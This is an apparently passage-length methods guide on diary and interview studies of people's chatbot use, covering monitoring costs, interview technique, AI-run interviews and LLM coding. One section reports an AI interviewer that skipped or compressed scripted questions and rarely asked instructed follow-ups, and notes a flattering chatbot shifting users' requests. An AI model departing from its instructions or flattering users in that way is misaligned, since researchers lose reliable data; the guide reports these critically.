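| Clinician responds to 11 distress alerts, 30 minutes each, at $100 an hour | 5.5 hours | $550 |
| Total | About 73 hours | $3,175 |

This is nearly three times the $1,130.50 that Cao and colleagues' payment scheme comes to for the 25 patients they analysed, and it excludes paying the clinician to be on call. With patients like the veterans, the calls alone would take about 21 hours and cost around $2,100. Brenner and colleagues reduced this work by not calling again when a participant's risk was stable. They reached a veteran in 89 calls and judged the risk to be low in 83 of them, so most were brief.

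The assistant can save time by starting each day with the three answers most likely to reveal danger: what the patient now believes, what she has done about it, and how worried she is. At half a minute per patient, this takes about 13 minutes a day. The full reading can wait until the team prepares the exit interviews, when somebody has to do it anyway. Reading only on weekdays would save no time, because 75 entries would be waiting on Monday morning and would take more than six hours to read.

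AI can also flag entries. Glasner and colleagues had an LLM read each conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts. In a separate test on dialogues that clinicians had labelled, it flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of the 309 without any warning signs. At that rate, it would raise four or five false alarms in 700 diary entries. But the test did not cover medical advice, and an entry such as "stopped the tablets, feel much better" contains no distress for a classifier to detect. Using an LLM would also mean sending every entry to another company, so for a study of 25 people, it is better to have a person spend 13 minutes each morning reading the entries.

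## Interviewing participants before, during and after the diary

Interviews can fill gaps in diary entries. If a patient's entry ends "felt calmer," an interviewer can ask what she thought was wrong with her and what she would have done without the chatbot. A four-week diary study has time for four kinds of interview.

| Interview | When | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The week before the diary | 60 minutes | Her history with illness, doctors and AI, and what she expects from a chatbot |
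| Short | Twice during the diary | 15 minutes | Clearing up entries while she still remembers them |
| Exit | Around day 40, after the last follow-up questions | 75 minutes | Reconstructing what happened, with the entries and chat logs to hand |
| Follow-up | Three months later | 30 minutes | How things turned out, and which habits lasted |

This comes to 195 minutes per patient, or about 81 hours of conversation for 25 patients, not counting transcription. Teams with less time can hold the first interview during the introductory session and replace the short interviews with a written question.

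The first interview records participants' expectations before later events can change how they remember them. A patient misled by a chatbot, for example, may later say that she never trusted it. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, researchers first interviewed 18 people about their motives, their worries and how chatbots compared with other sources of support. Eight of them then kept a diary for four weeks and gave exit interviews about how their relationship with the chatbot had changed, so the study can compare before and after for only those eight.

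A first interview can also reveal to participants what the researcher is looking for. In a health study, it is safer to open with "Tell me about the last time something about your health worried you" and wait to see whether participants mention AI.

Short interviews during a study let researchers ask about decisions before participants forget them. For *Beyond the Human-AI Binaries* (2025), researchers interviewed three academic writers every two weeks for four months, and the writers brought their drafts and ChatGPT histories. The recordings total 405 minutes, or about 17 minutes per interview if each writer was interviewed eight times. But talking about a habit every two weeks may change it, so in a study of ordinary use, interviewers should only ask participants to clarify what they wrote, for example, "On Tuesday you wrote 'same as before'. Same as what?"

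The follow-up interview covers events the diary was too short to include, such as a diagnosis. It can also show whether a patient kept asking a chatbot about her health after researchers stopped collecting entries.

### Reconstructing one event

People tend to describe their better habits when an interviewer asks how they "usually" use AI. The critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan set out in 1954, avoids this by asking about one specific event. The interviewer finds out what led up to it, what the person did, and what happened as a result.

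Bodei, Brumby and colleagues (2026) used the technique with 12 postgraduates in *Co-Writing with AI*. After an overview of how each student wrote, the interviewer asked them to recall a recent assignment that had counted towards a grade and went through how they had used AI at each stage of writing it.

Participants may pass over an exchange that wrongly reassured them, as they may in video diaries of chosen moments. With a full diary, the researcher can choose some of the incidents to discuss. Cao and colleagues based their exit interviews on entries that were ambiguous or that recorded key decisions or critical health incidents. Adding one dull entry is worthwhile, because turning points alone make anyone's chatbot use look dramatic. An exit interview can cover three or four entries at 15 to 20 minutes each.

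Suppose the woman with the numb toes wrote this on the first evening: "9.40 pm, in bed. Two toes numb. Asked what causes it because my cousin has diabetes. It listed several things and said see a doctor if it persists. Felt calmer." She rang her doctor's surgery nine days later.

Without showing the woman her diary entry, the interviewer says, "Tell me about the evening you noticed your toes. Start wherever you like." The woman talks for four minutes about her bath, her cousin's foot operation and a bad night's sleep, and mentions the chatbot only in passing. If the interviewer had started with the entry, the woman would probably have started with the chatbot, making it seem more central to her evening than it was.

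Next, she opens the entry and the conversation on her own phone, so she can scroll past anything private. The interviewer asks her to show how far she read that night. She points to the list of causes and says she has never seen the sentence below it, which advises people with a family history of diabetes to get a blood test soon. The diary could not have revealed this, and neither could the chat log, which shows what the chatbot wrote but not what she read.

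The interviewer then goes through the decision in small steps, asking what she thought was going on when she put the phone down, what she thought she might do about it, and what she took "persists" to mean. She says she took it to mean "a couple of weeks" and had thought of ringing in the morning. Throughout, the interviewer has to separate what the participant knew that evening from what she has learned since. It helps to ask "Did you know that then?", because by now she has had a diagnosis and may remember being more worried than she was.

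The interviewer asks "What happened next?" and she describes the following days. She asked the chatbot about her new shoes on day 4 and stopped wearing them. On day 10 a third toe went numb and she rang. She remembers the shoes as the chatbot's idea, but in the log, she is the one who brought them up. The interviewer notes the difference and doesn't argue, since Zindulka and colleagues found that after working with an AI, people often misremember whether an idea was theirs or the AI's.

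By now the interviewer has a simple explanation, that a reassuring answer kept her from the doctor, and looks for a case that doesn't fit it. "Was there a time in these four weeks when the chatbot put your mind at rest and you still asked someone?" She describes day 16, when it told her that a rash was probably harmless and she showed it to a pharmacist the same afternoon. Asked what was different, she says that you can just walk into a pharmacy, whereas the surgery's receptionist had been short with her in the spring. Two events can't settle the matter, but the researcher now has a second explanation, which has little to do with AI, to explore with the other patients.

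The interviewer waits until the end to go through anything the chatbot got wrong or the participant misread, because doing so earlier would change her account.

### Leading questions and hidden use

In that interview, it is better to ask "What was in your mind about the toes the next morning?" and, later, "What made you ring on the day you did?" than "Did the chatbot's reassurance stop you from ringing the doctor?" The last question reveals what the researcher suspects, as such wording would on a diary form. The first two let the participant bring up the chatbot herself if it mattered.

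Follow-up questions are leading more often than prepared ones because the interviewer makes them up on the spot. "How did you check that?" implies that a sensible person would have checked. "What did you do after you read it?" is more neutral. Changing a participant's words can also lead her, so if she wrote "calmer", the interviewer should ask about "calmer" and not about "trust".

Leading questions are hardest to avoid when asking about AI use that people hide. Interviewers sometimes presume the behaviour ("When you ask it before ringing the surgery...") because participants find it easier to go along with a presumption than to admit the behaviour unprompted. But this also pushes people who have never done it to say they have. Describing several kinds of behaviour as ordinary is more even-handed: "Some people ask a chatbot first, some ring first and some do neither. How did it go with you?"

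The setting matters at least as much as the wording. Bodei and colleagues recruited from a programme that trained students to use AI and formally allowed it as an aid, so the students had less to fear from being honest. But the findings may not apply to students who could be punished for using AI. A study of patients can get part of the same benefit if the interviewer doesn't work at the patient's clinic and tells her who will see the transcript.

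Interviewers can also ask about the secrecy itself. "Who knows that you ask it about your health?" is easier to answer than "Are you embarrassed about it?", and the follow-up "What would your doctor make of it?" often brings out the reason for the secrecy. In the interviews with professionals that Anthropic (2025) published, one fact-checker said, "I don't tell anyone my process", and 69% of the 1,000 people in the general sample mentioned social stigma attached to using AI at work.

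Some people grow more candid over several interviews, so a change in what they report may not be a change in what they do. In *Designing for Learning with Generative AI is a Wicked Problem*, Scalzer and Hunt (2025) describe a student, Pat, who at first avoided generative AI because it "seemed like a trap". By the last interview, he was using it to get "all the right answers" on graded work. Pat's use of AI probably did change, because he had called himself a "notorious cheater" in the first interview and so had little reason to hide AI use then. Asking other participants early on about something mildly discreditable and unrelated to AI could give researchers a similar check.

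### Repeating interviews over months or years

Researchers have spaced repeated interviews about AI very differently.

| | Chinese digital painters | Students on a creative media course | Daily chatbot users in three countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 at the start, 14 in the last year | 14 | 51 |
| Schedule | One interview a year, 2021 to 2025 | Four, about a month apart | Video diary, long interview, then a follow-up with 12 people |
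| Length | 60 to 90 minutes | 42 to 102 minutes | 120 minutes, then 60 |
| Best suited to | Slow changes in work and values | Changes during one course | Checking the researchers' interpretation |

*Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports yearly interviews with 17 painters. The interviews began before image generators became widely available, so they recorded the painters' early views as they held them. In 2021, one painter compared AI to a toy and did not think it could be a threat. A painter asked in 2025 to look back might easily have remembered being worried all along. But the data had gaps, because only 13 of the 17 gave all five interviews and each interview had to cover a whole year from memory.

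Scalzer and Hunt held their first interview before the course introduced generative AI, which gave them a baseline. Their paper analyses only the first and last interviews of two students, whom they chose for their detailed and thought-provoking accounts. It therefore shows that one of them, Pat, changed, but not in which month or whether the change was typical of the 14 students.

Beacock and colleagues followed their video diaries with interviews in people's homes and offices, where many participants scrolled through their recent AI chats with the researchers watching. In each country, four participants also gave a joint interview with a friend or relative. These joint interviews revealed differences between what participants said about their AI use and what people close to them had noticed. For example, a husband may remember his wife asking a chatbot about her toes every night for a week,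 while she remembers asking twice. But his presence can also keep her from speaking, so researchers should interview her alone first and hold the joint interview only if she agrees.

The researchers used the last round, held online with 12 people, to test their interpretations. They had picked participants whose earlier interviews were especially complex and rich. This makes the test lenient, because articulate people who have already enjoyed two hours of attention may be inclined to agree. A stricter test would include people whose accounts contradict the interpretation, and would offer them two readings to choose between. For example, an interviewer could say, "Some of what you told me sounds as if the chatbot made you wait, and some of it sounds as if the surgery did. Which is closer, or is it neither?"

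#### Whether to change the questions

Meng and colleagues used the same interview guide for five years, with four blocks on background, experience with generative AI, attitudes to it, and the future. The argument for keeping the questions fixed is strong when a study is meant to make comparisons, because a change in the answers can't then come from a change in the questions.

But the same words can change meaning over time. In 2021, the painters took "generative AI" to mean things like avatar makers and Photoshop's retouching filters, and a few years later they meant programs that paint a whole picture from a sentence. The researchers therefore asked about each year's actual tools and workflows, and treated the shift in meaning as a finding. With an unchanged guide, interviewers also can't follow up on what someone said last time, and participants notice the repeated questions and may recite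 their earlier answers.

Adapting the guide solves these problems, but a new theme in the third interview may then be there only because the researcher started asking about it. For most studies, the best compromise is to keep a small core of questions fixed and change the rest. The core questions should ask about events and avoid naming technology, as in "Tell me about the last time you wanted to know something about your health. What did you do first?" That question will mean the same in five years, whatever people are using by then. The researcher should record when each of the other questions entered the guide, so that nobody later mistakes the effect of a new question for a new concern among participants.

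Researchers also have to decide when to remind participants of their earlier answers. Telling a patient "In March you said you'd never trust the AI with medicines" puts pressure on her to be consistent. It is better to ask the question again first, then show her the old answer and ask what she makes of any difference.

### When a chatbot asks the questions

Chatbots can now run both diaries and interviews. In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"*, Glazko, Cha and colleagues (2025) used them to study their own use of generative AI ("GAI"). All eight researchers used it regularly and were neurodivergent, a term that covers conditions such as autism and ADHD. For a month each in 2024, they recorded their use by talking to DiaryGPT, a version of ChatGPT with scripted questions, and then answered questions from a second chatbot, InterviewGPT. They submitted 55 diary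 links containing 67 reflections.

The diary worked reasonably well after a change of tone. One researcher compared the first version to "a horribly bad therapist", and most preferred a plainer replacement. Four of the eight had trouble with the interview. When one returned from a break, the chatbot squeezed 20 of the 54 questions into two. After another remarked that the questions were repetitive, it skipped 22 of them. A third lost half an interview to a technical fault, and a fourth asked for a list of the remaining questions and answered only some. The chatbot also asked few follow-up questions, although it had been instructed to ask them. Later models are probably better at keeping to a script, but a team should still compare every transcript with the interview guide.

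*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of AI and human interviewers. The researchers randomly assigned university students to a text chat with either an AI or a trained but non-expert human, both using the same interview guide on asking for academic help. They analyzed 41 interviews.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
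| Total text from the student (characters) | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Average answer (characters) | 112 | 150 |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI collected more text in about the same time, mainly because it took three seconds to produce a question and the humans took 39. The differences in answer length and specificity could be chance, but with so few students, a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points in specificity is also possible. Text chat probably also put the humans at a disadvantage because they could not use their voice or face to build trust. On the first day, the AI repeated questions and in one interview produced long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded its four interviews and revised the system. The result supports using AI in large studies that would otherwise rely on briefly trained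 assistants. Guven and colleagues do not claim that it can replace an expert interviewer.

#### Candour

Some people tell an AI interviewer more than they would tell a person. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a study of personalised health advice, participants told an AI-run diary things they would not normally have shared with other people, such as a relative's death. This could help researchers study hidden chatbot use, since a patient who is ashamed of asking a chatbot before her doctor may find it easier to admit this to another chatbot.

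These are participants' own impressions, and feeling able to say more doesn't make an account more accurate. In Anthropic's interviews, 65% of professionals said AI mainly helped them do tasks and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In Claude's usage records, the split was nearly even, at 47% to 49%. The two groups were different people and may have used different tools, but the gap resembles the one between self-reports and logs in studies without an AI interviewer. Some participants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* also gave shallower answers because they had no human listener to make an effort for.

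*Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 participants, confirmed that people overshare when a chatbot interviews them about a sensitive topic. Letting participants revise the transcript with an AI's help reduced the personal information they disclosed without lowering the quality of the data.

#### Follow-up and emotion

An exit interview depends on follow-up questions that nobody could have written in advance. *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* (2026), from a society for research on quality of life, includes an early test of AI as the interviewer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet conducted a clinical trial exit interview with one person playing a patient with lung cancer, and the evaluation covered its probing, empathy, removal of personal details and summary. A role play can catch crude faults with little effort. But someone playing a patient has no real fear to hide and no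 reason to change the subject, so the test can't show how the AI would handle a patient who is afraid and avoids the topic.

Participants in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated their AI interviewer above the midpoint for politeness, clarity, impartiality and compassion, though lower for compassion than for the other three. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for sensitive topics and for interviews where follow-up questions are not pivotal and emotion is not central. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) recommends AI interviewers for short, focused, low-risk work. An exit interview with someone who is ill fits most of these conditions poorly, even when the topic is sensitive.

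#### Scale and independence

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI to conduct 80,508 interviews. The invitation said each would take 10 to 15 minutes, so human interviewers would have needed about 13,000 to 20,000 hours. The AI asked everyone a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups. Many people began by talking about productivity but, when asked what lay behind it, said they wanted more time with their families. This shows that a simple follow-up question can work at this scale, although asking people for their deeper hopes encourages such answers.

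The interviews just as clearly lose independence. Anthropic, which sells Claude, chose the questions, and Claude asked them and then sorted the answers. It asked about hopes before concerns, and everyone interviewed already used Claude. In the earlier study of professionals, the AI interviewer's standing instructions included the researchers' hypotheses about each group, which could steer its follow-up questions in ways that are hard to spot in any one transcript. Anthropic also acknowledged that people might answer differently because an AI was asking them about AI. Nearly 98% of participants in that study rated their satisfaction with the conversation at 5 or more out of 7.

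In the larger study, one South Korean user described growing distant from a friend while confiding in Claude, and told the interviewer, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." This person saw the interviewer and the product as the same, and some people will be kinder to a product when talking to it, while others may be harsher. Outside researchers can reduce this problem by using a different company's model, asking about problems first in half the interviews, and having people read a random sample of transcripts. These steps don't help with studying change over time, because each person gave only one interview, but Anthropic has announced a further study of Claude's effects on users' wellbeing over time.

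Privacy depends on where the model runs. The neurodivergent researchers were anonymous to one another, but OpenAI held their conversations, and one worried that somebody could break in and extract the chat histories. Guven and colleagues avoided this by running a small model on their own server, so no outside company received the interviews. Running the diary inside the chatbot under study also puts the diary entries into the participant's chat history, where they could inflate usage counts based on a donated log.

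Exit interviews of 75 minutes with 25 patients take about 31 hours in total, so an AI interviewer would save little time, and the team would lose the unplanned questions a human interviewer would ask. If the team wants to use one, the short interviews are the best place for it, with a locally run model, a fixed list of clarifying questions and a person who reads the answers the same day.

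## Tracing change over time in diaries and transcripts

After the exit interviews, a team with 25 patients may have about 500 diary entries, 25 long transcripts and many chat logs. To look for change, it is safer to work out what happened to each patient first and then compare patients. Comparing everything from week 1 with everything from week 4 can mislead, because weekly totals can shift even when no patient does anything differently.

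### From entries to histories

The researcher first puts each patient's entries, chats, follow-up answers and interview passages into one file, in order of time. Every item needs two dates, one for when the event happened and one for when the patient described it. If the woman with the numb toes says on day 40 that she was frightened on the first evening, the remark goes next to her first entry, where she wrote that she felt calmer. It doesn't replace that entry, because the file would then lose the change in her account. Meng and colleagues kept the painters' yearly accounts separate for this reason. In 2022, one painter at a large game company thought AI could not do the studio's work. By 2025 the painter had left and described employers using AI's speed to cut pay.

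The researcher then codes the chats, giving each code a definition that another person could apply. "Asked for a decision" might cover "Should I ring the doctor?" but not "What can cause numb toes?" The researcher also codes events around the time of each chat, such as an appointment or a test result.

The coded entries then go into a table with a row for each person and a column for each week. In this invented example, each cell shows the number of health questions in which a patient asked the chatbot to decide something.

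| Patient | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Diagnosis on day 9 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | None |
| C | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Weekly calls from a nurse from day 8 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | No entries | No entries | Left the study on day 14 |

The share of the patients' questions that asked for a decision rose from 6 of 16 (38%) in week 1 to 6 of 11 (55%) in week 4, but only because D, who never asked for decisions, stopped writing. Among the three who stayed, it was 6 of 11 in both weeks, since A's requests rose, C's fell by the same amount and B's stayed the same. Reporting only the overall share could make this look like growing reliance on AI.

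The table needs different marks for "asked nothing" and "no entry". Meng and colleagues treated years without records as missing data and made claims about change only for painters with records from the relevant years.

The researcher then writes a short history of each person. Scalzer and Hunt call theirs "pen portraits". They decided on a focus, designed a structure, filled it in and then interpreted the result. For the woman with the numb toes, a history might read:

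One participant asked a chatbot about numbness on day 1 but didn't read as far as its advice on blood tests. On day 4 she suspected her new shoes and stopped wearing them. She rang the surgery on day 10, when a third toe went numb, and on day 16 she showed a rash to a pharmacist, although the chatbot had described it as harmless. She wrote very little in her diary from day 19, and it is unclear whether she was asking the chatbot less or only recording less.

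The last sentence matters as much as the others, because gaps tend to disappear once somebody starts summarising the summaries.

The researcher compares people only at this stage. If A and two others began asking for decisions after a diagnosis, the researcher next looks for patients who received a diagnosis but did not start asking for decisions. Those cases will either weaken the explanation or show what else it must include.

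### One analyst or several

In the emotional-support study by Volpato and colleagues, one researcher coded all the diaries, interviews and chats, and kept a journal about how their own views and experience, including occasional use of AI for emotional support, might affect their interpretation. The whole team discussed five versions of the themes from the diaries and interviews. This method, reflexive thematic analysis, treats the analyst's judgment as a resource.

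Two members of Meng and colleagues' team separately coded all five years of interviews with two painters and agreed on more than 80% of passages. One of them then coded the remaining interviews. The team used the agreement rate to check that both coders applied the codes consistently, not as evidence that the themes were right.

Percent agreement overstates how consistently coders apply a rare code. Suppose two people each apply "asked for a decision" to 10 of 100 entries but choose the same entry only five times. They agree on 90 entries, the five they both coded and the 85 that neither did. But two people who each picked 10 entries at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no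 more agreement than chance would produce, and by a common convention anything above 0.61 is "substantial".

Good agreement between coders supports statements such as "14 of 25 patients asked a chatbot before a doctor", because another team using the same definitions should get a similar count. It can't show that the codes capture anything important, since two people can agree perfectly on a shallow code. A single reflective researcher can go further into meaning, for example by arguing that patients who say they are "checking" are really asking for permission. Readers can judge this interpretation by the quotations and by how well the argument handles patients who don't fit. However, the researcher can't claim that someone else would have found the same themes.

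A diary study can reasonably combine coding by consensus with reflexive analysis if it uses them for different tasks. For example, two coders can record what patients asked and when, while one analyst interprets what the advice meant to them. Glessmer (2026), in notes on this literature, calls mixing the two methods methodologically incoherent, which is right if researchers use an agreement score to validate an interpretation.

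Coders may also become less consistent as they work, which can distort a study of change. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) compares human codes with those of an LLM-based tool, and the two diverged slightly more over the last fifth of the documents. The human coders may have become tired or begun to apply the codes differently. If a tired coder codes every patient's week 4 entries last, the fatigue will look like a change in the patients. Coding one person's whole diary before starting the next spreads the fatigue across the weeks.

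### A rewritten prompt

The diary entries of one participant in the emotional-support study, whom the paper calls Xiam, show change within a person. In the second entry, Xiam felt "unseen" and disconnected from the AI's responses "again", and had doubts about the prompt, the instructions Xiam had written for how the chatbot should respond. In the third, Xiam "felt more seen" and mentioned having changed the prompt since the second. Volpato and colleagues categorized this as learning to shape the AI's responses, which 17 of the 24 participants described.

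The dates show that the disappointment came before the rewriting and the improvement after it, an order that Xiam might not have remembered correctly in an interview. The word "again" suggests that there was more than one bad conversation.

The two entries still don't show that the new prompt caused the improvement. Xiam may have brought an easier problem to the second conversation, or been in a better mood. The company may have updated the model in between. People also tend to rewrite prompts after unusually disappointing conversations, and the next conversation would probably be better even with the old prompt.

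If the chats show that the new prompt asked for shorter answers and more questions, and that the AI's replies changed in those ways, the prompt becomes a much better explanation. The researcher can also ask, "What did the AI do differently, and did you ever go back to the old version?" If the participant went back to the old prompt even once and was disappointed again, that would be stronger evidence than their reflections on the new one. In a study of ordinary use, the researcher should only ask whether this happened, because suggesting it would change the behaviour under study.

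### Did the person, the product or the situation change?

Xiam may have learned something, the product may have changed, or Xiam's circumstances may have changed. These three possible causes come up in all research on AI use over time.

| Cause | Pattern that points to it | Ways to check | What can spoil the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person learned | The change comes after a similar amount of use, whatever the date | Staggered starts; asking "What do you do differently now, and since when?" | People may credit themselves with what an update did |
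| The product changed | Many users of one product change on about the same date | Dated release notes; the model's name in each entry | Companies can adjust a product without renaming it |
| Circumstances changed | The change follows an event in that person's life | Dates of appointments, results and deadlines; asking what else was going on | The event may fall in the same week as an update |

Staggered starts separate the first two causes because patients reach the same date with different amounts of experience. Suppose half the patients start their diaries on 1 March and half on 15 March, and a new model comes out on 22 March, which is day 22 for the first group and day 8 for the second. If both groups' questions get longer from 22 March, the new model is the more likely reason. If they get longer from about day 15 in each group, the more likely reason is practice or the effect of keeping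 a diary.

Circumstances that affect AI use can be easy to see when all participants share them. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Live with AI*, analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates and found that activity dropped during spring break, the summer and the winter holidays. A researcher who studied these students only from April to July could have mistaken the summer drop for a loss of interest in ChatGPT. Patients don't share a calendar, so a researcher studying them needs the relevant dates for each patient.

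*Bowling with ChatGPT* used donated ChatGPT histories that recorded model names, which helped separate changes in the product from changes in its users. Over the period studied, the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as claims to feel glad, rose from about 30% to about 60%, while the share of users' messages that treated ChatGPT as human-like stayed between 20% and 30%.

Other results from the same data are harder to attribute to either users or ChatGPT. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, especially after the release of GPT-4o. Users may have become more willing to follow suggestions, or ChatGPT may have made more of them. Health was also a more common topic with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, but the GPT-4o conversations took place later, so the effect of the model is hard to separate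 from change over time.

An experiment can show that the product alone can change what people ask. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a chatbot that flattered them, one that contradicted them or one that did neither. People asked for judgments and decisions slightly more often with the flattering chatbot (5.4% of messages) and the contradicting one (5.5%) than with the neutral one (4.4%).

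Sometimes the causes can't be separated even in principle. A new model may start asking patients about their age and medicines, and a patient may learn from this to mention them at the start. The update then caused the learning, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two was responsible. In other cases there is too little evidence. If a patient is diagnosed in the same week that she gets a new model, the researcher can't tell from her diary alone which one made her questions longer, and can say only that they got longer after both.

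### When the participants change

Patient D showed how people who leave can create a trend. People who join can too, a problem Cheng and colleagues had to deal with in their donated logs. Their 52 donors sent 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026, but the earliest three-month period contained only 82 messages from three people. The latest contained 23,714 from all 52.

The researchers examined whether people increasingly asked chatbots for verdicts on personal matters, including ready-written messages. Across all donors, these requests rose from 7.3% of messages in the earliest period to 13.0% in the latest. This is weak evidence that people's behavior changed, because the earliest figure represents only six of 82 messages and nearly all of the later donors were absent at the start.

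To remove the effect of newcomers, the researchers gave each donor a separate baseline in their statistical model, so that only changes from that donor's own earlier messages counted. With this method, the result depends on which total the requests are divided by.

| Measure, within the same person | Change per year | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for verdicts as a share of personal questions | Odds ratio 1.40 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63) | Clear rise |
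| Requests for verdicts as a share of all messages | Odds ratio 1.09 (P = 0.24) | No clear change |
| Number of requests for verdicts | 2.27 times as many | Clear rise |
| Number of messages of any kind | 2.02 times as many | Clear rise |

An odds ratio of 1.40 means the odds rise by 40% a year. Someone who wanted a verdict in half of their personal questions (odds of 1 to 1) would want one in about 58% a year later (1.4 to 1).

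The four rows are consistent with each other. People sent twice as many messages each year, and requests for verdicts grew only slightly faster than the rest. But within personal questions, which made up just 30,645 of the 140,834 messages, people moved from asking for options towards asking for answers. Requests for ready-written messages also fell steeply, which held down verdict requests as a share of all messages. Without the writing requests, that share rose too, with an odds ratio of 1.30. These results give some support to the claim that people are handing over more of their personal judgments to AI, but not to the claim that their AI use as a whole is turning into requests for verdicts.

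Cheng and colleagues compare people with themselves, but acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes in users from changes in the models. The donors also had to be regular users of AI for personal questions when they signed up, so the sample excluded anyone who had tried this and given it up.

Requests for an interpretation, such as why a partner had gone quiet, grew fastest (odds ratio 1.76), but this was also one of the classifier's least accurate labels. Of 30 test messages it labelled as requests for interpretation, one human expert agreed on 9 and another on 14. Many of the others were requests for a judgment, which is also a kind of verdict, but some were not personal questions at all. The classifier seemed to react to the topic, so the label could have become more common just because donors wrote more about relationships, even if what they wanted had not changed.

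A small diary study can't use such models with much confidence, but it can follow the same principle. The researcher can report how many people each week's figure covers and repeat the comparison with only those who took part throughout. Meng and colleagues made clear whom they were counting when they wrote that "five of the 14 participants with 2025 records" had seen falling pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment.

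### Choosing cases for their vividness

Papers are too short to print every participant's history, so researchers have to choose. Scalzer and Hunt printed the two richest of 14 accounts. Pat described coming to use generative AI for graded work, while Jay became worried about AI's environmental impact, used AI less and learned less about it. They conclude from this that teaching with generative AI is a "wicked problem", in which progress on one goal can undo progress on another.

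Two cases can show that this happens, but people who have changed dramatically usually have more to say than people who haven't. If the other 12 students had used AI a bit more each month and felt fine about it, their interviews would have been duller and the paper would look the same. Yet the abstract states that "students developed concerning patterns" without saying how many. Xiam is also a vivid case, as one of only two participants who wrote nearly as much in their chats as the AI did.

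The researcher can avoid this problem by choosing cases according to their position in the table of people by weeks. A paper might present one patient whose requests for decisions rose, one whose requests fell, one who stayed the same and one who left, and report how many other patients resemble each of them. The researcher should set the rule for choosing cases before rereading the transcripts for quotations, because it is very hard to leave out a good quotation after finding it.

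### LLMs as coders

LLMs can code transcripts in minutes, and several recent tests have compared them with people. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score 60 interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes, from no evidence to explicit evidence, and compared its scores with those agreed on by two experts. The kappa between the model and the experts was 0.36 to 0.43 with the first instructions and 0.49 to 0.61 with refined ones. Even the best version matched the experts on all four themes for only 47% of the transcripts.

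The refined instructions had passed a trial on five transcripts with a kappa above 0.61. On the 60 new ones, they reached only 0.49 until the researchers also told the model to reason in steps. Researchers who test a prompt on a handful of interviews can therefore expect it to do worse on the rest. Tang and colleagues also ran the model ten times on each transcript and took the majority vote. This improved accuracy only slightly but showed which decisions were unstable and needed human attention.

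Short texts and concrete codes are easier for LLMs to code. Ammari and colleagues wrote a codebook by hand and had GPT-4o apply it to students' ChatGPT messages, with kappas of 0.75 to 0.91 against human judgments. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026), an LLM counted mentions of topics such as consent procedures in 23 interviews, and its count matched the human count in 83% to 87% of transcripts. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are now old, and newer models may do better, though when Cheng and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreement with their human experts was slightly lower. The experts agreed with each other only at 0.67, so there may be little room for improvement when the categories are debatable.

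The human codes can also be wrong. In the comparison that found signs of tired coders, between 66% and 96% of the LLM's errors, depending on the type of error and the dataset, came from human codes that didn't follow the written definition. This suggests that an LLM could be useful as a second reader, with the researcher rereading the passages where it disagrees with the human code.

LLMs do worse when they have to come up with the codes themselves. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used them to code interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models produced about 3,000 codes on average. Grouping these brought the number below 100, but the grouped codes were more often invented, distorted or stereotyped. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the human analyst found more, smaller themes than the LLM did, and in a study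 of illness those smaller themes may be the useful ones.

When two LLMs check each other's coding, a quick consensus doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had pairs of LLMs code four datasets and argue over their disagreements. Accuracy was higher where the argument was intense and unresolved. Unlike human coders, the models seldom asked questions to clear up uncertainty.

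In studies of change, the pattern of errors matters more than their number. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that errors leaning in one direction can bias conclusions even when agreement is high. Suppose patients ask for a decision in 20% of entries throughout a study, and an LLM spots 90% of these requests in long entries but only 50% in short ones. If four fifths of the entries are long in week 1 and one fifth in week 4, the LLM will find requests in about 16% of entries in week 1 and 12% in week 4. Researchers could then conclude that the patients had become more independent, when they had only started writing shorter entries.

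The team should check the LLM's coding against a person's separately for early and late entries. They should also run every entry through the same version of the model, since an update halfway through would mean that different models coded the two halves of the study. The model also needs the earlier entries as context, because an entry like "Same answer. Fine." can't be coded without them.

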